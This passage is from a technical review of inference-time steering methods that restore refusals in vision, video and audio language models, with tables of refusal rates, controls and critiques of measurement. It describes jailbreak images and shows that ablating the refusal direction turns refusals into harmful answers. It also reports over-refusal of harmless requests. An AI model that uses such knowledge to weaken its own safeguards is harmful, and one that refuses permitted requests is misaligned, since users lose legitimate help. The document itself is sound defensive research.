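The researchers also ran MARS without the coloured images. These are the ViSU refusal rates:

| Model | Safe, no centring | Unsafe, no centring | Safe, centred | Unsafe, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | 4.0% | 26.4% | 1.3% | 43.3% |
| Molmo2 | 99.2% | 97.1% | 7.3% | 68.1% |
| InternVL 3.5 | 63.9% | 72.8% | 10.3% | 70.4% |
| Qwen3-VL | 14.8% | 97.9% | 2.2% | 78.5% |
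| Qwen3.5 | 5.3% | 66.4% | 0.6% | 51.1% |

Molmo2's 97.1% refusal rate on unsafe images is not enough to show that the method works, because the model also refuses many safe images. Centring makes the method usable in Molmo2 and InternVL. In the two Qwen models it acts more like a stricter threshold for refusal, because refusal falls for both safe and unsafe images and the difference between them narrows, from 83 to 76 points in Qwen3-VL. In Gemma it raised refusal of unsafe images and brought MMMU-Pro accuracy back up from 17.2% to 26.6%, which a stricter threshold alone would be unlikely to do. Centring also changes the distance $r$, so the uncentred version may have been pushing Gemma's activations too far.

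The estimate needs very little data. With 8 coloured images instead of 128, refusal of unsafe images fell by 4.4 points in Molmo2 and changed by less than one point in the other models.

### Video

Video-SafetyBench pairs 2,264 harmful videos with prompts that sound harmless. Steering raised refusal most in Qwen3-VL, by 59.4 points, and that model's refusal rate ranged from 65% to 99% across 13 categories of harm. Molmo2 refused 69.2% of the time in the main results, or 67.8% in the breakdown by category. InternVL refused only 11.9% of the time, compared with 70.4% on images, so success on images doesn't ensure success on video in the same model.

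The test's main weakness is that it has no safe videos. MARS uses no video data, so the offset comes from still images. If videos shift activations further towards refusal than still images do, the gate will also open on harmless videos, and refusal will rise just as much. Molmo2's results on still images show how complete this failure can be.

One published example shows why some refusals are hard to interpret. A user showed Qwen3-VL a video of a "Stop the Candidate" sign and asked how to organise the activity in it to demonstrate public opposition. The unsteered model gave a guide that included checking local permits. With MARS, the model began by declining to help with illegal or harmful activities, then explained how to hold a peaceful protest. An evaluation that looks for refusal phrases counts this response as a refusal.

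### VLM-Guard: a gate without centring

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *VLM-GUARD*, had already combined a text-derived direction with a gate. They used 64 harmful and 64 harmless "How to" questions, subtracted the activations in pairs, and applied singular value decomposition to find the few directions $V$ that account for most of the differences. The gate $g$ is 1 if the activation has a positive projection onto the first direction and 0 otherwise. The method then amplifies the part of the activation that lies along those directions:

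$$h^* = h + \alpha\,g\,hV^{\top}V.$$

With a single direction, this is the first formula from MARS plus a gate. The paper also describes removing the same directions from the activation to reduce the image's influence. Removing them first would leave nothing to amplify, so the actual procedure is unclear from the published formulas.

Liu and colleagues tested only LLaVA-1.5-7B. Out of 100 harmful instructions, the model gave harmful answers to 15 when they were plain text and 34 when they came with a blank image. VLM-Guard reduced these to 4 and 6. On 100 requests that need both the image and the text, VLM-Guard reduced harmful answers from 72 to 6, although reminding the model to be responsible reduced them to 10. With the blank image, the reminder only reduced harmful answers from 34 to 32.

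The paper checks that the answers remain fluent but reports no refusal rate on harmless requests. A model that gave a fluent refusal to every request would do better than VLM-Guard on all of these tests. MARS without centring refused nearly all of Molmo2's safe images, so the low attack rates aren't enough to show that VLM-Guard separates harmful requests from harmless ones.

### Refining a direction on risky images

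MARS works best when the image alone is enough to raise the refusal score. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Xiao, Cui and colleagues, 2026) examines requests whose danger is clear only from the image and the words together. In a pilot test, Qwen3-VL-8B responded safely to 98.3% of requests with explicit harmful text, but to only 53.3% when the hazard was in the picture. The researchers read 200 of its failures. In 37%, the answer did not address the dangerous part of the picture. For example, the model gave tips on clear communication for a scene in which a woman points a gun at a man. In the other 63%, the model responded to the risky content without treating it as a risk, as when it identified a pistol and then explained how to swap its parts.

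Xiao and colleagues' method, SRT, starts with a vector equal to the average activation on harmful text that the model refuses, minus the average on risky image-text requests that it answers. Adding this vector at most layers made the model more likely to refuse ordinary questions as well as risky ones. But at layer 16 in Qwen3-VL-8B and layer 15 in Gemma-3-12B, it raised refusal of risky requests much more than refusal of harmless ones. These layers come just before those where steering has the strongest effect on refusal. Xiao and colleagues suggest that adding the vector there makes the model attend more to danger, while later layers still determine whether it refuses. In support of this, steering increased the model's attention to image tokens with harmful meanings.

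SRT then trains the vector with the model's weights frozen. The training keeps the vector's effect on risky requests at least as strong as before and reduces its effect on harmless ones, both inside a later layer and in the probabilities of the next word. It uses 300 risky examples from the benchmark VLSBench and 217 harmless ones from MM-Vet. SRT's final vector is therefore not text-derived, although the refusals it builds on come from text.

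The table gives the percentage of unsafe answers before and after SRT. In SIUO, the image and the text are each harmless alone. VLSBench combines harmless text with dangerous images, and FigStep puts harmful written instructions in the image.

| Model | SIUO | VLSBench | FigStep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 46.7 → 19.8 | 34.1 → 1.5 | 28.6 → 8.2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 68.9 → 23.4 | 69.4 → 3.0 | 31.8 → 1.0 |
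| InternVL2-8B | 61.7 → 41.3 | 76.4 → 15.5 | 43.0 → 19.6 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 70.1 → 31.1 | 89.2 → 11.7 | 42.8 → 1.4 |

Training on the same benchmark improves the VLSBench scores only slightly. When Xiao and colleagues trained on SIUO instead, only 3.2% of Qwen3-VL's answers and 2.7% of Gemma's on VLSBench were unsafe. Results on HoliSafe, another benchmark, were much weaker. For harmless text with unsafe images, 59% to 91% of answers still counted as unsafe after SRT, partly because the scoring is based on refusal phrases and doesn't count warnings as safe.

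SRT has no gate, so it adds the vector to harmless requests as well. The stable MM-Vet scores are only weak evidence that this does no damage, because all 217 MM-Vet questions were in the training set. MME is a better test because it wasn't used in training, and its scores changed by at most about 1%. On SIUO, the share of answers that were both safe and helpful rose from 38% to 70% in Qwen3-VL-8B, so the model is doing more than refusing. Some refusals are still odd. For example, the steered model declined to explain how to invite a friend to play a piano duet with both hands when the photograph showed someone with one arm.

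The comparison also includes ShiftDC, the caption-based correction from Zou and colleagues. In Qwen3-VL-8B, it left the rate of unsafe answers at 35% on VLSBench and raised it from 57% to 86% on the HoliSafe requests whose image and text are each harmless alone.

### Refusing by topic

A company might want a biology tutor to answer questions about biology and decline all others, even harmless ones. In *Steering to Say No*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a method for this called CR-VLM and tested it on LLaVA-1.5 (7B and 13B), Idefics3-8B and InstructBLIP-7B.

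These models often ignore an instruction to refuse, so there are few real refusals from which to compute a direction. Yang and colleagues instead append a fixed refusal such as "Sorry," to each off-topic question, and subtract the average activation without it from the average activation with it. The same trick should work on written questions, so it could help MARS with poorly aligned models. A small network then learns when and how to steer:

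$$h' = h + \alpha\,p(h)\,\Delta(h),$$

where $\Delta(h)$ is the change it proposes and $p(h)$ is a gate between 0 and 1. The training set has 200 permitted and 200 off-topic questions with images. The network learns to move off-topic activations along the refusal vector and to leave permitted ones where they are. Another part of the training pushes the average changes for the two groups to be at right angles.

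Human evaluators found that the steered models refused 79.5% to 99.5% of off-topic questions and at most 10.5% of permitted ones. Without the right-angle term, LLaVA-1.5-7B also refused 80.5% to 100% of permitted questions. The network had evidently learned one general push towards refusal, even though its training data marked which questions to answer. Yang and colleagues tested only restrictions by school subject, one at a time, so the method's performance on other kinds of restriction, such as a local law, is unknown.

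In *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient*, Suresh, Dayal and colleagues (2026) steer a different kind of refusal, for questions that can't be answered from the image. They compute the direction by comparing such questions that the model naturally refuses with those it answers anyway. In InternVL3 and Qwen2.5-VL, steering had a smaller effect than fine-tuning, but they found no sign that it made the models refuse ordinary requests to describe an image. They warn that a refusal doesn't show that the model detected the missing evidence. Similarly, a refusal in response to a photograph of something dangerous doesn't show that the model recognized the danger.

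### What multimodal data buys

A direction learned from text is often good enough to produce a refusal. Training on images mainly helps with deciding when to use it, as Wang and colleagues also found with OmniSteer. In CR-VLM, the labelled questions supply a rule about topics, which a general refusal direction could not contain. In SRT, the risky image-text examples help find a layer where steering is selective. The training that follows mattered more in Gemma-3-12B than in Qwen3-VL-8B. It made Gemma more useful, raising its MME score from 2,002 to 2,084, but less safe, raising its rate of unsafe answers on SIUO from 11% to 23%.

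D'Incà and colleagues compared MARS with SASA, which uses more data but did not do better on every test. SASA trains a classifier on multimodal activations, including some from jailbreaks, and replaces the answer with a fixed refusal when it detects harm. It refused at least 98% of MM-SafetyBench requests in every model, well above MARS, and 76.9% of harmful videos in InternVL, compared with 11.9% for MARS. But it also refused 71.1% of safe images in Gemma, lowered InternVL's MMMU accuracy by 10 points, and caught only 20.1% of unsafe ViSU images in Qwen3-VL, compared with 78.5% for MARS.

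The gate's threshold can also be set on ordinary harmless inputs, as with a harm probe. This takes more work than using coloured rectangles but less than assembling a labelled set of harmful images. For Qwen3.5, including exam questions among the harmless inputs would have exposed the problem before deployment.

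## Testing whether a transferred direction does the work

With MARS, Qwen3-VL refused most unsafe images, but showing that the text refusal direction was responsible requires a matched random control. The ShiftDC and ReGap papers lack one. Yin, Bodin and colleagues (2026) ran such controls on five open models in *A Cross-Architecture Audit of Direction-Based Inference-Time Defences in Vision-Language Models*.

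### One layer of LLaVA

Yin and colleagues started with harmful prompts that each model refused when there was no image. The prompts came from four collections of image attacks: FigStep, HADES, JailBreakV and MM-SafetyBench. For each prompt $x$, they recorded the activation with a harmless image and with no image, and called the difference $\Delta h(x)$. They averaged these differences, after scaling each to length one, to find the direction $\hat g$ in which images move the activations. They then gave the model the prompt with its jailbreak image, meaning one designed to get a harmful answer, and subtracted the image shift at one layer:

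$$h' = h - \lVert\Delta h(x)\rVert\,\hat g.$$

The push is therefore as long as the shift that a harmless image causes for the same prompt. The random control subtracts a vector of the same length, in a new random direction for every prompt. Half of the prompts served to compute $\hat g$ and the other half to test it. For layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B, with 63 test prompts, the results were:

| Condition | Refusal rate | Prompts refused |
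|---|---|---|
| Text only | 1.000 | 63 |
| With jailbreak image | 0.159 | 10 |
| Image shift subtracted | 0.619 | 39 |
| Random vector subtracted | 0.159 | 10 |

Both pushes were the same length, so the 29 extra refusals must come from the direction.

The text-only refusal rate is 1.000 because the researchers kept only prompts that the model refused as text. Almost any change to these prompts, even rewording them, would probably lower the rate, so the fall to 0.159 may overstate the effect of images. The comparison between 0.619 and 0.159 doesn't have this problem, since both conditions use the same prompts and images.

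The refusal rate of 0.619 is uncertain because the same intervention at the same layer gave 0.349 in a later comparison of defences and 0.325 in a 40-prompt test of steering strength. The researchers attribute the 0.349 to mixing calibration prompts with test prompts. But testing on calibration prompts normally makes a method look better, and the unsteered and random rates were 0.159 in both runs. The runs may have used different steering strengths, since doubling the standard strength in the strength test raised refusal from 0.325 to 0.725, although the paper describes a plateau. The gain over the unsteered rate at this layer is therefore 46 percentage points in the original run and 19 in the defence comparison.

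### Fifteen cells

The full audit covers five models (LLaVA-1.5-7B, LLaVA-1.5-13B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, Qwen2-VL-2B and Pixtral-12B) at an early, a middle and a late layer, giving 15 model-layer cells with 47 to 65 test prompts each. A cell passed if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the image shift and the random control lay above zero. Thirteen cells passed. Because some of the 15 could pass by chance, Yin and colleagues also applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error rate by the number of tests, and 11 cells still passed.

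The four that didn't were the earliest layers tested in four of the five models. Refusal rose by 6 to 29 points at the early layers and by 54 to 79 at the late ones. There is good evidence that the direction matters from the middle layers onward, but a study that tested only early layers could easily have missed the effect.

Subtracting the image shift might also have worked by making the model unable to use the picture. To check for this, the researchers used MMBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about images. On 190 questions in English, LLaVA-1.5-7B scored 68.9% normally, 68.4% with steering at layer 16 and 33.2% without the images, so the steered model could still use the picture. Across all 15 cells, steering lowered accuracy by at most 2.6 points. These questions can't reveal over-refusal, where a model refuses harmless requests that sound risky, and the audit doesn't test for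 it.

### The text-derived direction

Unlike the image shift, the audit's "CMRM-like" direction is derived from text. The researchers computed it from text prompts that the model refused and text prompts that it answered. The name is misleading, because CMRM subtracts the effect of a meaningless image, which is closer to the audit's image shift. The audit's "ShiftDC-like" direction is the average shift from jailbreak images minus the average shift from harmless ones, whereas ShiftDC itself uses a direction computed from text. The audit therefore compares kinds of direction, and its results shouldn't be used to rank the published methods.

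These are the refusal rates at the late layer of each model, from the run that compared defences. "Instruction" is an emphatic order to ignore the image.

| Model | Unsteered | Random | Text refusal direction | Image shift | Jailbreak minus harmless shift | Instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 0.185 | 0.154 | 0.338 | 0.523 | 0.708 | 0.277 |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 0.215 | 0.246 | 0.477 | 0.369 | 0.769 | 0.308 |
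| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.323 | 0.277 | 0.446 | 0.646 | 0.508 | 0.662 |
| Qwen2-VL-2B | 0.208 | 0.229 | 0.521 | 0.438 | 0.896 | 0.479 |
| Pixtral-12B | 0.213 | 0.234 | 0.681 | 0.745 | 0.532 | 0.766 |

The text refusal direction gave a higher refusal rate than the random control in 13 of the 15 cells and the same rate in the other two. On average, it raised refusal by 17 points over no steering. This is fairly direct evidence that a direction computed from text can restore refusal when an image is present, and that a random direction can't. But the effect varies a lot. Refusal rose from 0.188 to 0.771 at layer 20 of Pixtral, but didn't change at layer 16 of LLaVA-1.5-7B.

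In the audit, this direction has the same accuracy as the image shift in all 15 cells, both on the English questions and on a second set about Chinese culture. Two different vectors are very unlikely to match on all 30 scores, so the figures for at least one of them are probably wrong.

No defence was best overall. For each defence, Yin and colleagues counted the cells in which no other defence did better on both refusal and accuracy. The instruction qualified in nine, the image shift and the jailbreak difference in seven each, and the text refusal direction in two. The random control also qualified in two, both in Pixtral. It recovered almost no refusals there, but accuracy happened to be 3 to 4 points higher than without steering on a test of only 98 questions. The instruction's nine cells are not all independent successes, because an instruction has no layer, so each model's result is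 counted up to three times. The emphatic wording of the instruction raised refusal by an average of 27 points, while a plain request to ignore the image raised it by only about 8.

The researchers also tried each model's image shift on another model. They could do this only with LLaVA-1.5-13B and Pixtral-12B, whose activations are the same size (5,120 entries). On 20 prompts, Pixtral's own direction raised its refusal rate from 0.15–0.30 to 0.70–0.90, depending on the layer, but LLaVA's direction left it at 0.15 or below. Pixtral's direction had no effect on LLaVA either. The two directions were almost at right angles, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.04. This is expected for separately trained models, because the same activation entry doesn't mean the same thing in each. Each model therefore needs its own direction, though the result doesn't show that the models respond to images in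 different ways.

### Does the direction carry the signal?

A similar check applies to detection. Harmless and jailbreak images moved the activations in much the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.75 to 0.99. The paper's probe on the whole activation distinguished the two kinds of image with an average AUROC of 0.988, but the position along the shared direction alone gave only 0.66. Removing that direction before fitting the probe changed its AUROC by less than 0.01, so most of the information must be available elsewhere in the activation. This seems to contradict the paper's conclusion that the distance moved along the shared direction is what distinguishes the two kinds of image.

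### A harder control than a random vector

Outperforming a random vector is weak evidence that the refusal labels gave the direction its effect. Activations vary mostly along a limited number of directions, and a random vector with thousands of entries is almost at right angles to all of them. A direction computed from real activations may have more effect simply because it lies where the model's activations normally vary.

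A shuffled-label control tests this more directly. The experimenter randomly reassigns the labels "refused" and "answered" to the same activations, computes a new difference of means, and scales it to the length of the original vector. The new vector comes from the same data but contains no systematic information about refusal.

Suresh and colleagues used both controls in their study of questions that can't be answered from the image. Their direction comes from inputs with images, so the study illustrates the method but doesn't test transfer from text. They computed the direction from 5,000 questions, chose the layer and strength on 250 others, and tested on 900 questions about 176 new images. They shuffled labels only within each type of question, so the shuffled direction would also work if the real one worked just because the refused set contained more questions of one type.

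The table shows the change in refusal, in percentage points. The first number is for the plain question, and the second is for a prompt that begins with an instruction to refuse if the image lacks evidence.

| Model | Real direction | Shuffled labels | Random vector |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | +8.0, +8.3 | −1.6, −1.9 | −0.1, −3.6 |
| InternVL3-8B | +4.4, +3.9 | −0.4, −1.4 | −2.0, −1.9 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +5.2, +9.7 | 0.0, −0.8 | −0.8, −1.9 |

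The real direction did better than both controls in every case, and all 12 confidence intervals for the differences exclude zero. Before scaling, it was also 4 to 9 times as long as the shuffled version, which suggests that it reflects more than sampling noise.

In three of the six tests, however, the random vectors lowered refusal by more than chance would explain. The largest reported advantage over a random vector, 11.9 points in InternVL3-2B, combines an 8.3-point gain from the real direction with a 3.6-point loss from the random one. Reporting only the difference would overstate the method's effect.

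One random vector per model is also too few to show how a typical one behaves. The audit partly avoids this problem by drawing a new vector for each prompt. Another solution is to repeat the whole test with 19 random vectors. If the real direction were no different from them, it would beat all 19 only one time in 20.

Suresh and colleagues repeated the steering with seven versions of the prompt, keeping the layer and strength fixed. Refusal rose in all 21 combinations of model and prompt, by a net 1.1 to 15.1 points. On the plain questions, for example, Qwen2.5-VL refused 9.4% that it had answered before steering and answered 4.2% that it had refused, for a net rise of 5.2 points. For 14% to 24% of questions, moving the same instruction from before the question to after it changed whether the model refused, so any comparison of steering methods has to keep the prompt fixed.

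### Two ways to count refusals

The audit's main measure checks whether the start of a response contains a typical refusal phrase. Yin and colleagues also had another language model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, judge whether each response refused or complied. The two measures give very different pictures of the same experiment:

| | Phrase matching | Model judge |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal rate with jailbreak image, unsteered | 0.11 to 0.32 | 0.81 to 0.95 |
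| Average gain from subtracting the image shift | 0.41 | 0.08 |

Phrase matching and the judge agreed on only 43% of the labels. Agreement can fall below 50% without the labels being random if one method counts many more refusals than the other. For example, if phrase matching counts 20% of responses as refusals and the judge counts 90%, they can agree on at most 30%, even if the judge accepts every refusal that phrase matching finds. The important disagreement is over whether the unsteered models resist most of the attacks, as the judge's labels indicate, or give in to most of them, as phrase matching indicates.

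The judge counts soft refusals and deflections as refusals. If a model responds to the photograph of the cleaning fluids with a warning about toxic gas and no instructions, phrase matching may count that response as compliance. But the judge can also misclassify a vague or confused answer as a refusal. Human labels for a sample of the responses are needed to show which measure is more accurate.

Both measures support the claim that direction matters. The judge scored more responses as refusals with the image shift subtracted than with a random vector in 13 of the 15 cells, and the random vectors had almost no average effect. The average gain of 0.08 is also a fair share of the 0.05 to 0.19 still possible above the judge's baseline. But the difference between 8 in 100 and 41 in 100 matters to a developer who wants to know how many harmful answers the defence prevents. D'Incà and colleagues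 also used phrase matching for their refusal rates, so MARS's responses are worth scoring a second way.

Phrase matching can also overcount refusals. Some responses contain a refusal and then attempt an answer, and Suresh and colleagues had their judge, Qwen3.5, mark these separately. When they fine-tuned InternVL3-2B with ORPO, a method that trains on preferred and rejected answers, 33% of its responses to the plain questions were mixed in this way. An apology for a missing picture could also match a refusal phrase. This is a particular risk in the audit's text-only condition, because the text of some image attacks refers to the picture.

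The judge also recorded the reason for each refusal, which a single refusal rate would not show. Of the new refusals that steering produced, between 43% and 82% cited a lack of visual evidence, and most of the others gave no clear reason.

### Towards refusal or away from it?

Three papers seem to disagree about how images move activations. ShiftDC's says they move towards "safe", MARS's finds that they project towards refusal, and the audit reports an average cosine similarity of 0.35 between the text refusal direction and the image shift. Their measurements differ in several ways:

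| | ShiftDC | MARS | Audit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text direction | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus accepted | Refused and answered prompts, order not given as a formula |
| Position read | Last prompt token | Last template marker | Not stated |
| Image input compared with | Same request with a caption | Zero | Same request without an image |
| Models | LLaVA-1.5, MiniGPT-4 | Qwen3-VL, Gemma 3, InternVL 3.5 | LLaVA-1.5, Qwen2-VL, Qwen2.5-VL, Pixtral |

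The audit's sign is the least clear, but its cosine of 0.35 most likely means that images move activations towards compliance, in agreement with Zou and colleagues. Yin and colleagues describe the shared axis as running from refusal to compliance, and their steering results fit that description. Subtracting the text direction raised refusal in 13 cells and lowered it in none, whereas subtracting a vector that pointed towards refusal should have lowered it. If the text direction did point towards refusal, the positive cosine would mean that images push the models towards refusing, which would be odd because the same models refuse far less with images.

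MARS's result is compatible with this because MARS measures from a different starting point. Suppose a harmful request scores 30 on an axis that points towards refusal, and 24 with an image. The input with the image is 24 towards refusal when measured from zero, but 6 towards compliance when measured from the text version.

So the signs don't conflict, but the papers don't confirm one another. The audit used only requests that the models refused as text, so its results had more room to shift towards compliance than towards refusal. MARS used requests to caption pictures. The papers also used different models, and the direction of the shift may depend on the model, as the results of *The Uncontrolled Variable* suggest.

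The overlap in the audit is also modest. A cosine of 0.35 means about 12% of the shift's squared length lies along the text direction, and the individual cosines range from 0.17 to 0.65. The paper gives a probability of 0.00003 that all 15 cosines would be positive by chance, but this treats the three layers of each model as independent. Counting each model only once raises the probability to 1 in 32, or about 0.03. Shuffled-label directions would be a better baseline here than random vectors, for the same reason as in steering.

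One experiment could settle whether images move a given model towards compliance. Researchers would present each harmful and harmless request as text alone, with a caption, and with the image. They would then score every version at the last template marker, along a single direction defined as the activations for refused requests minus those for answered ones. Images would be having this effect if the image versions scored lower than the caption versions for both kinds of request.

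### A checklist for testing a direction

- Write the direction as a formula, including its sign, and state the layer, token position and baseline.
- Choose the layer and strength on data that the final test doesn't use, with no photographs in common.
- Report the results for no steering, for several random vectors of equal length and for a shuffled-label vector, each as a separate figure.
- Try several models and layers, and correct for the number of tests.
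- Use several hundred prompts where possible. With about 60, a refusal rate can be off by 12 points in either direction, compared with about 5 for 400.
- Measure accuracy on ordinary image questions and refusal of harmless requests that sound risky.
- Score refusal by phrase matching and with a model judge, and have people label a sample to check both.
- Include a written instruction as a baseline, in more than one wording.

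## Speech and video inputs

A user can speak an entire request instead of typing it. If someone asks aloud whether it is safe to mix two cleaning fluids, the words are the same as in a typed question, so a text-derived tool may work once the model has recognised them. But the recording also contains the speaker's tone, accent and apparent age. The text used to fit the tool had none of these, so the tool may fail to detect that the speaker is a child or is joking.

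Video adds order and duration, and it greatly increases the number of tokens. A clip with $T$ frames and $P$ patches per frame becomes $T \times P$ tokens, so 16 frames at LLaVA-1.5's 576 patches would make 9,216. The length of a clip affects how a probe should combine its token scores. Suppose every token scores 4 in a frame that shows a hazard and 0 in other frames. If only one of the 16 frames shows the hazard, the average score is 0.25. Taking the highest-scoring frame gives 4, but then any of the 16 frames can cause a false alarm. With a 5% false-positive rate per frame, the probe would flag 56% of harmless clips if frames were independent. The real figure would be lower because neighbouring frames look alike, but the threshold still has to be set on whole clips.

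### Vectors built from speech

In *SARSteer*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) turned harmful written questions into synthetic speech and paired each with a harmless question in similar words. For example, they paired a question about making a fake bank statement with one about obtaining an official statement. They used 100 pairs to compute steering vectors and 250 to test them. Every recording came with the same typed request for detailed steps.

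They first tried two differences of means computed from the recordings. One was the mean for harmless questions minus the mean for harmful ones. The other used only harmful questions and subtracted the mean for those the model answered from the mean for those it refused. The table shows the percentage of harmful spoken questions that got a harmful answer, according to a judge model.

| Model | No steering | Harmless minus harmful | Refused minus answered |
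|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 | 84.0 | 90.8 |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 | 72.4 | 30.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 | 58.8 | 52.3 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 | 62.8 | 15.2 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 | 50.8 | 26.8 |

The evidence from Lin and colleagues does not establish their conclusion that speech activations can't support this kind of steering, which they attribute to harmful and harmless speech being far apart at every layer. Their harmless-minus-harmful vector has the opposite sign to the refusal direction of Arditi and colleagues, so it should reduce refusal, and it did. In Qwen2.5-Omni, the published rates imply that refusal of harmful questions fell from 43.6% to 1.6%. The vector may therefore have steered the model well, but away from refusal instead of towards it.

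The sign doesn't explain why the other vector, which should have increased refusal, led to more harmful answers in four of the five models. Small samples may be part of the reason. If Kimi-Audio answered the 100 training questions at the same rate as the test questions, it answered only about 16 of them. But Qwen2-Audio answered and refused fairly similar numbers of questions and had the worst result, so the cause is unclear.

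Lin and colleagues also report a similarity score (centred kernel alignment) of 0.06 between harmful and harmless speech, compared with 0.67 for text. This measure subtracts each group's average before comparing the groups, so it does not capture the gap between the averages, which is all that a difference of means uses.

### Adding a refusal to the prompt

SARSteer's own vector avoids comparing different recordings. The model processes each harmful recording twice, once with the usual typed instruction and once with "I cannot assist with that." added to it:

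$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[h(a_i,\,t+p) - h(a_i,\,t)\big].$$

Here $a_i$ is the recording, $t$ is the instruction, and $p$ is the added refusal. Both runs use the same audio, so differences between recordings can't enter the vector directly.

The paper calls this vector text-derived because the contrast is in the text. But every activation comes from a prompt that contains speech, so the vector's success doesn't show that a vector computed from written requests alone works on speech. The method is closer to CR-VLM, which appends a fixed refusal to questions about images.

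Adding $v$ could make the model refuse harmless questions too. To limit this, SARSteer applies principal component analysis to the activations for 100 harmless recordings, which finds the directions along which they vary most. It puts the top 10 into the columns of a matrix $U$ and removes them from the vector:

$$v_\perp = v - UU^{\top}v.$$

SARSteer adds $v_\perp$ at every layer while the model writes its answer and, like SRT, has no gate. The model should still answer harmless questions if its decision to do so depends mainly on directions that SARSteer doesn't change. The ablation partly supports this, since the unmodified vector prevented about as many harmful answers but gave a worse balance between refusing harmful questions and answering harmless ones.

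The next table gives percentages before and after SARSteer. The balanced rate averages the share of harmful questions refused and the share of harmless questions not refused, so a model that refuses everything gets 50%.

| Model | Harmful answers | Balanced rate | Harmless questions refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2-Audio | 51.6 → 10.8 | 70.2 → 80.0 | not reported after steering |
| Kimi-Audio | 15.6 → 10.0 | 61.4 → 88.8 | not reported |
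| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 42.0 → 31.2 | 71.8 → 80.2 | 0.0 → 0.8 |
| Qwen3-Omni-30B | 7.2 → 5.2 | 95.3 → 94.0 | 1.0 → 1.6 |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 34.0 → 30.0 | 71.4 → 69.2 | 0.4 → 0.8 |

The three models with published over-refusal figures rarely refuse harmless questions, but their safety gains are much smaller than Qwen2-Audio's. In Voxtral, the balanced rate implies that refusal of harmful questions fell from 43.2% to 39.2%. The refusal rates came from phrase matching, while the judge model counted the harmful answers, which may explain why the two measures moved in different directions. The judge is probably more reliable, since human labels agreed with it on 90.8% of 500 responses, and in 43 of the 46 disagreements it had called a safe response unsafe.

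A safety prompt adapted from the image defence AdaShield allowed fewer harmful answers than SARSteer in all three of these models, but it made them refuse 54% to 55% of harmless questions. SARSteer's advantage is therefore mostly that it causes fewer refusals of harmless questions. Lin and colleagues compared SARSteer with prompts and other vectors, but not with a random vector of equal length.

### Where the refusal direction matters

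More direct evidence that speech activations contain a usable refusal direction comes from Foo and Lee (2026), in *Causal Localization of the Refusal Direction in Audio Language Models*. They computed the difference between harmful and harmless requests from 588 pairs of synthetic recordings. They then measured how strongly a model leans towards refusal from the scores $z_t$ that it gives to possible first tokens:

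$$G = \log\sum_{t\in R}e^{z_t} - \log\sum_{t\in C}e^{z_t}.$$

$R$ contains openings such as "I'm" and "Sorry", $C$ contains openings such as "Sure", and a positive $G$ means refusal is more likely. Adding the speech-derived direction to harmless requests in Qwen2.5-Omni raised $G$ by 7.24, while random directions changed it by −0.24. This result is hard to reconcile with Lin and colleagues' conclusion, although it covers only the first token, not the full answer.

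Foo and Lee then removed the direction at one layer at a time and tested the model on categories of harm that they hadn't used to compute it. The effect was largest at layer 17 of 28. It was close to zero at layer 8, strong from layer 14 and still about half its peak at layer 26. Removing the direction at layer 16 lowered the average $G$ from 6.85, where refusal openings are about 940 times as likely as compliant ones, to −0.25, where the two are nearly even. Removing random directions changed $G$ by at most 0.02.

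The same direction separated harmful from harmless requests almost perfectly at layer 8, so a probe's success at a layer doesn't show that refusal depends on that layer. The band of strong effects begins before the model's next-word prediction has formed. *Resurfacing Paralinguistic Awareness in Large Audio Language Models* (2026) applied the logit lens to Qwen2.5-Omni and found that the readings approached the model's final prediction only from layer 21 onward.

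At the projector, removing the corresponding direction lowered $G$ by only 0.013, and removing 16 directions together lowered it by 0.14. $G$ still depends on the audio, since blanking the encoder's whole output lowered it by 4.7 in a test on 16 recordings. The null result applies only to directions computed from each recording's average over time. A request's harmfulness usually depends on the whole sentence, so the refusal signal may form only after the language model has combined the words.

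In one test, Foo and Lee did use a text-derived direction. They computed it from the activations of Qwen2.5-Omni's language model on the written requests, then removed it while the model processed speech. The effect at layer 16 was 99% as large as that of removing the speech-derived direction, which is good evidence that a text-derived direction can affect how the model handles a spoken request. The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.76, lower than the 0.97 that Wang and colleagues found for audio in the same model with other requests.

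The recordings favoured transfer, though, because a synthetic voice read each written request word for word. The model might therefore recognise the words and then process them as it would text. Reworded recordings kept 75% of the effect, so shared wording can't explain all of it. Three other synthetic voices gave the same contrast between layer 16 and the projector, but Foo and Lee didn't test recordings of real people.

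It is also uncertain how much of the effect comes from harmfulness. The harmful requests were phrased naturally, but the harmless ones followed templates. When the harmless requests were also phrased naturally, the effect at layer 16 shrank from −7.10 to −1.79. Directions computed between two sets of harmless requests changed $G$ by 0.47 on average, but by as much as 1.89 in one case. Foo and Lee therefore call the direction refusal-linked.

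### A change in the first word

The strongest effects appeared in the middle and late layers of all five models in the study, but the effect on complete answers varied enormously:

| Model | Harmful requests refused before | Change in $G$ | Refusals that became harmful answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni-7B | 100% | −7.10 | 75% |
| Voxtral-Mini-3B | 60% | −5.56 | 49% |
| Audio Flamingo 3 | 68% | −4.22 | 24% |
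| Ultravox | 83% | −7.69 | 10% |
| DeSTA2.5 | 87% | −6.03 | 0% |

Part of the variation may come from the models' different starting values. The average $G$ was 13.12 for Ultravox and 8.18 for DeSTA2.5, so a fall of 6 to 8 would leave both leaning towards refusal. This comparison is rough because the starting values and the changes come from separate runs. Audio Flamingo 3 is hard to compare with the others because its direction was fitted and tested on the same 41 prompts. DeSTA2.5 is a weak test of speech because it receives a written transcript with the audio.

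### Reasoning vectors from written problems

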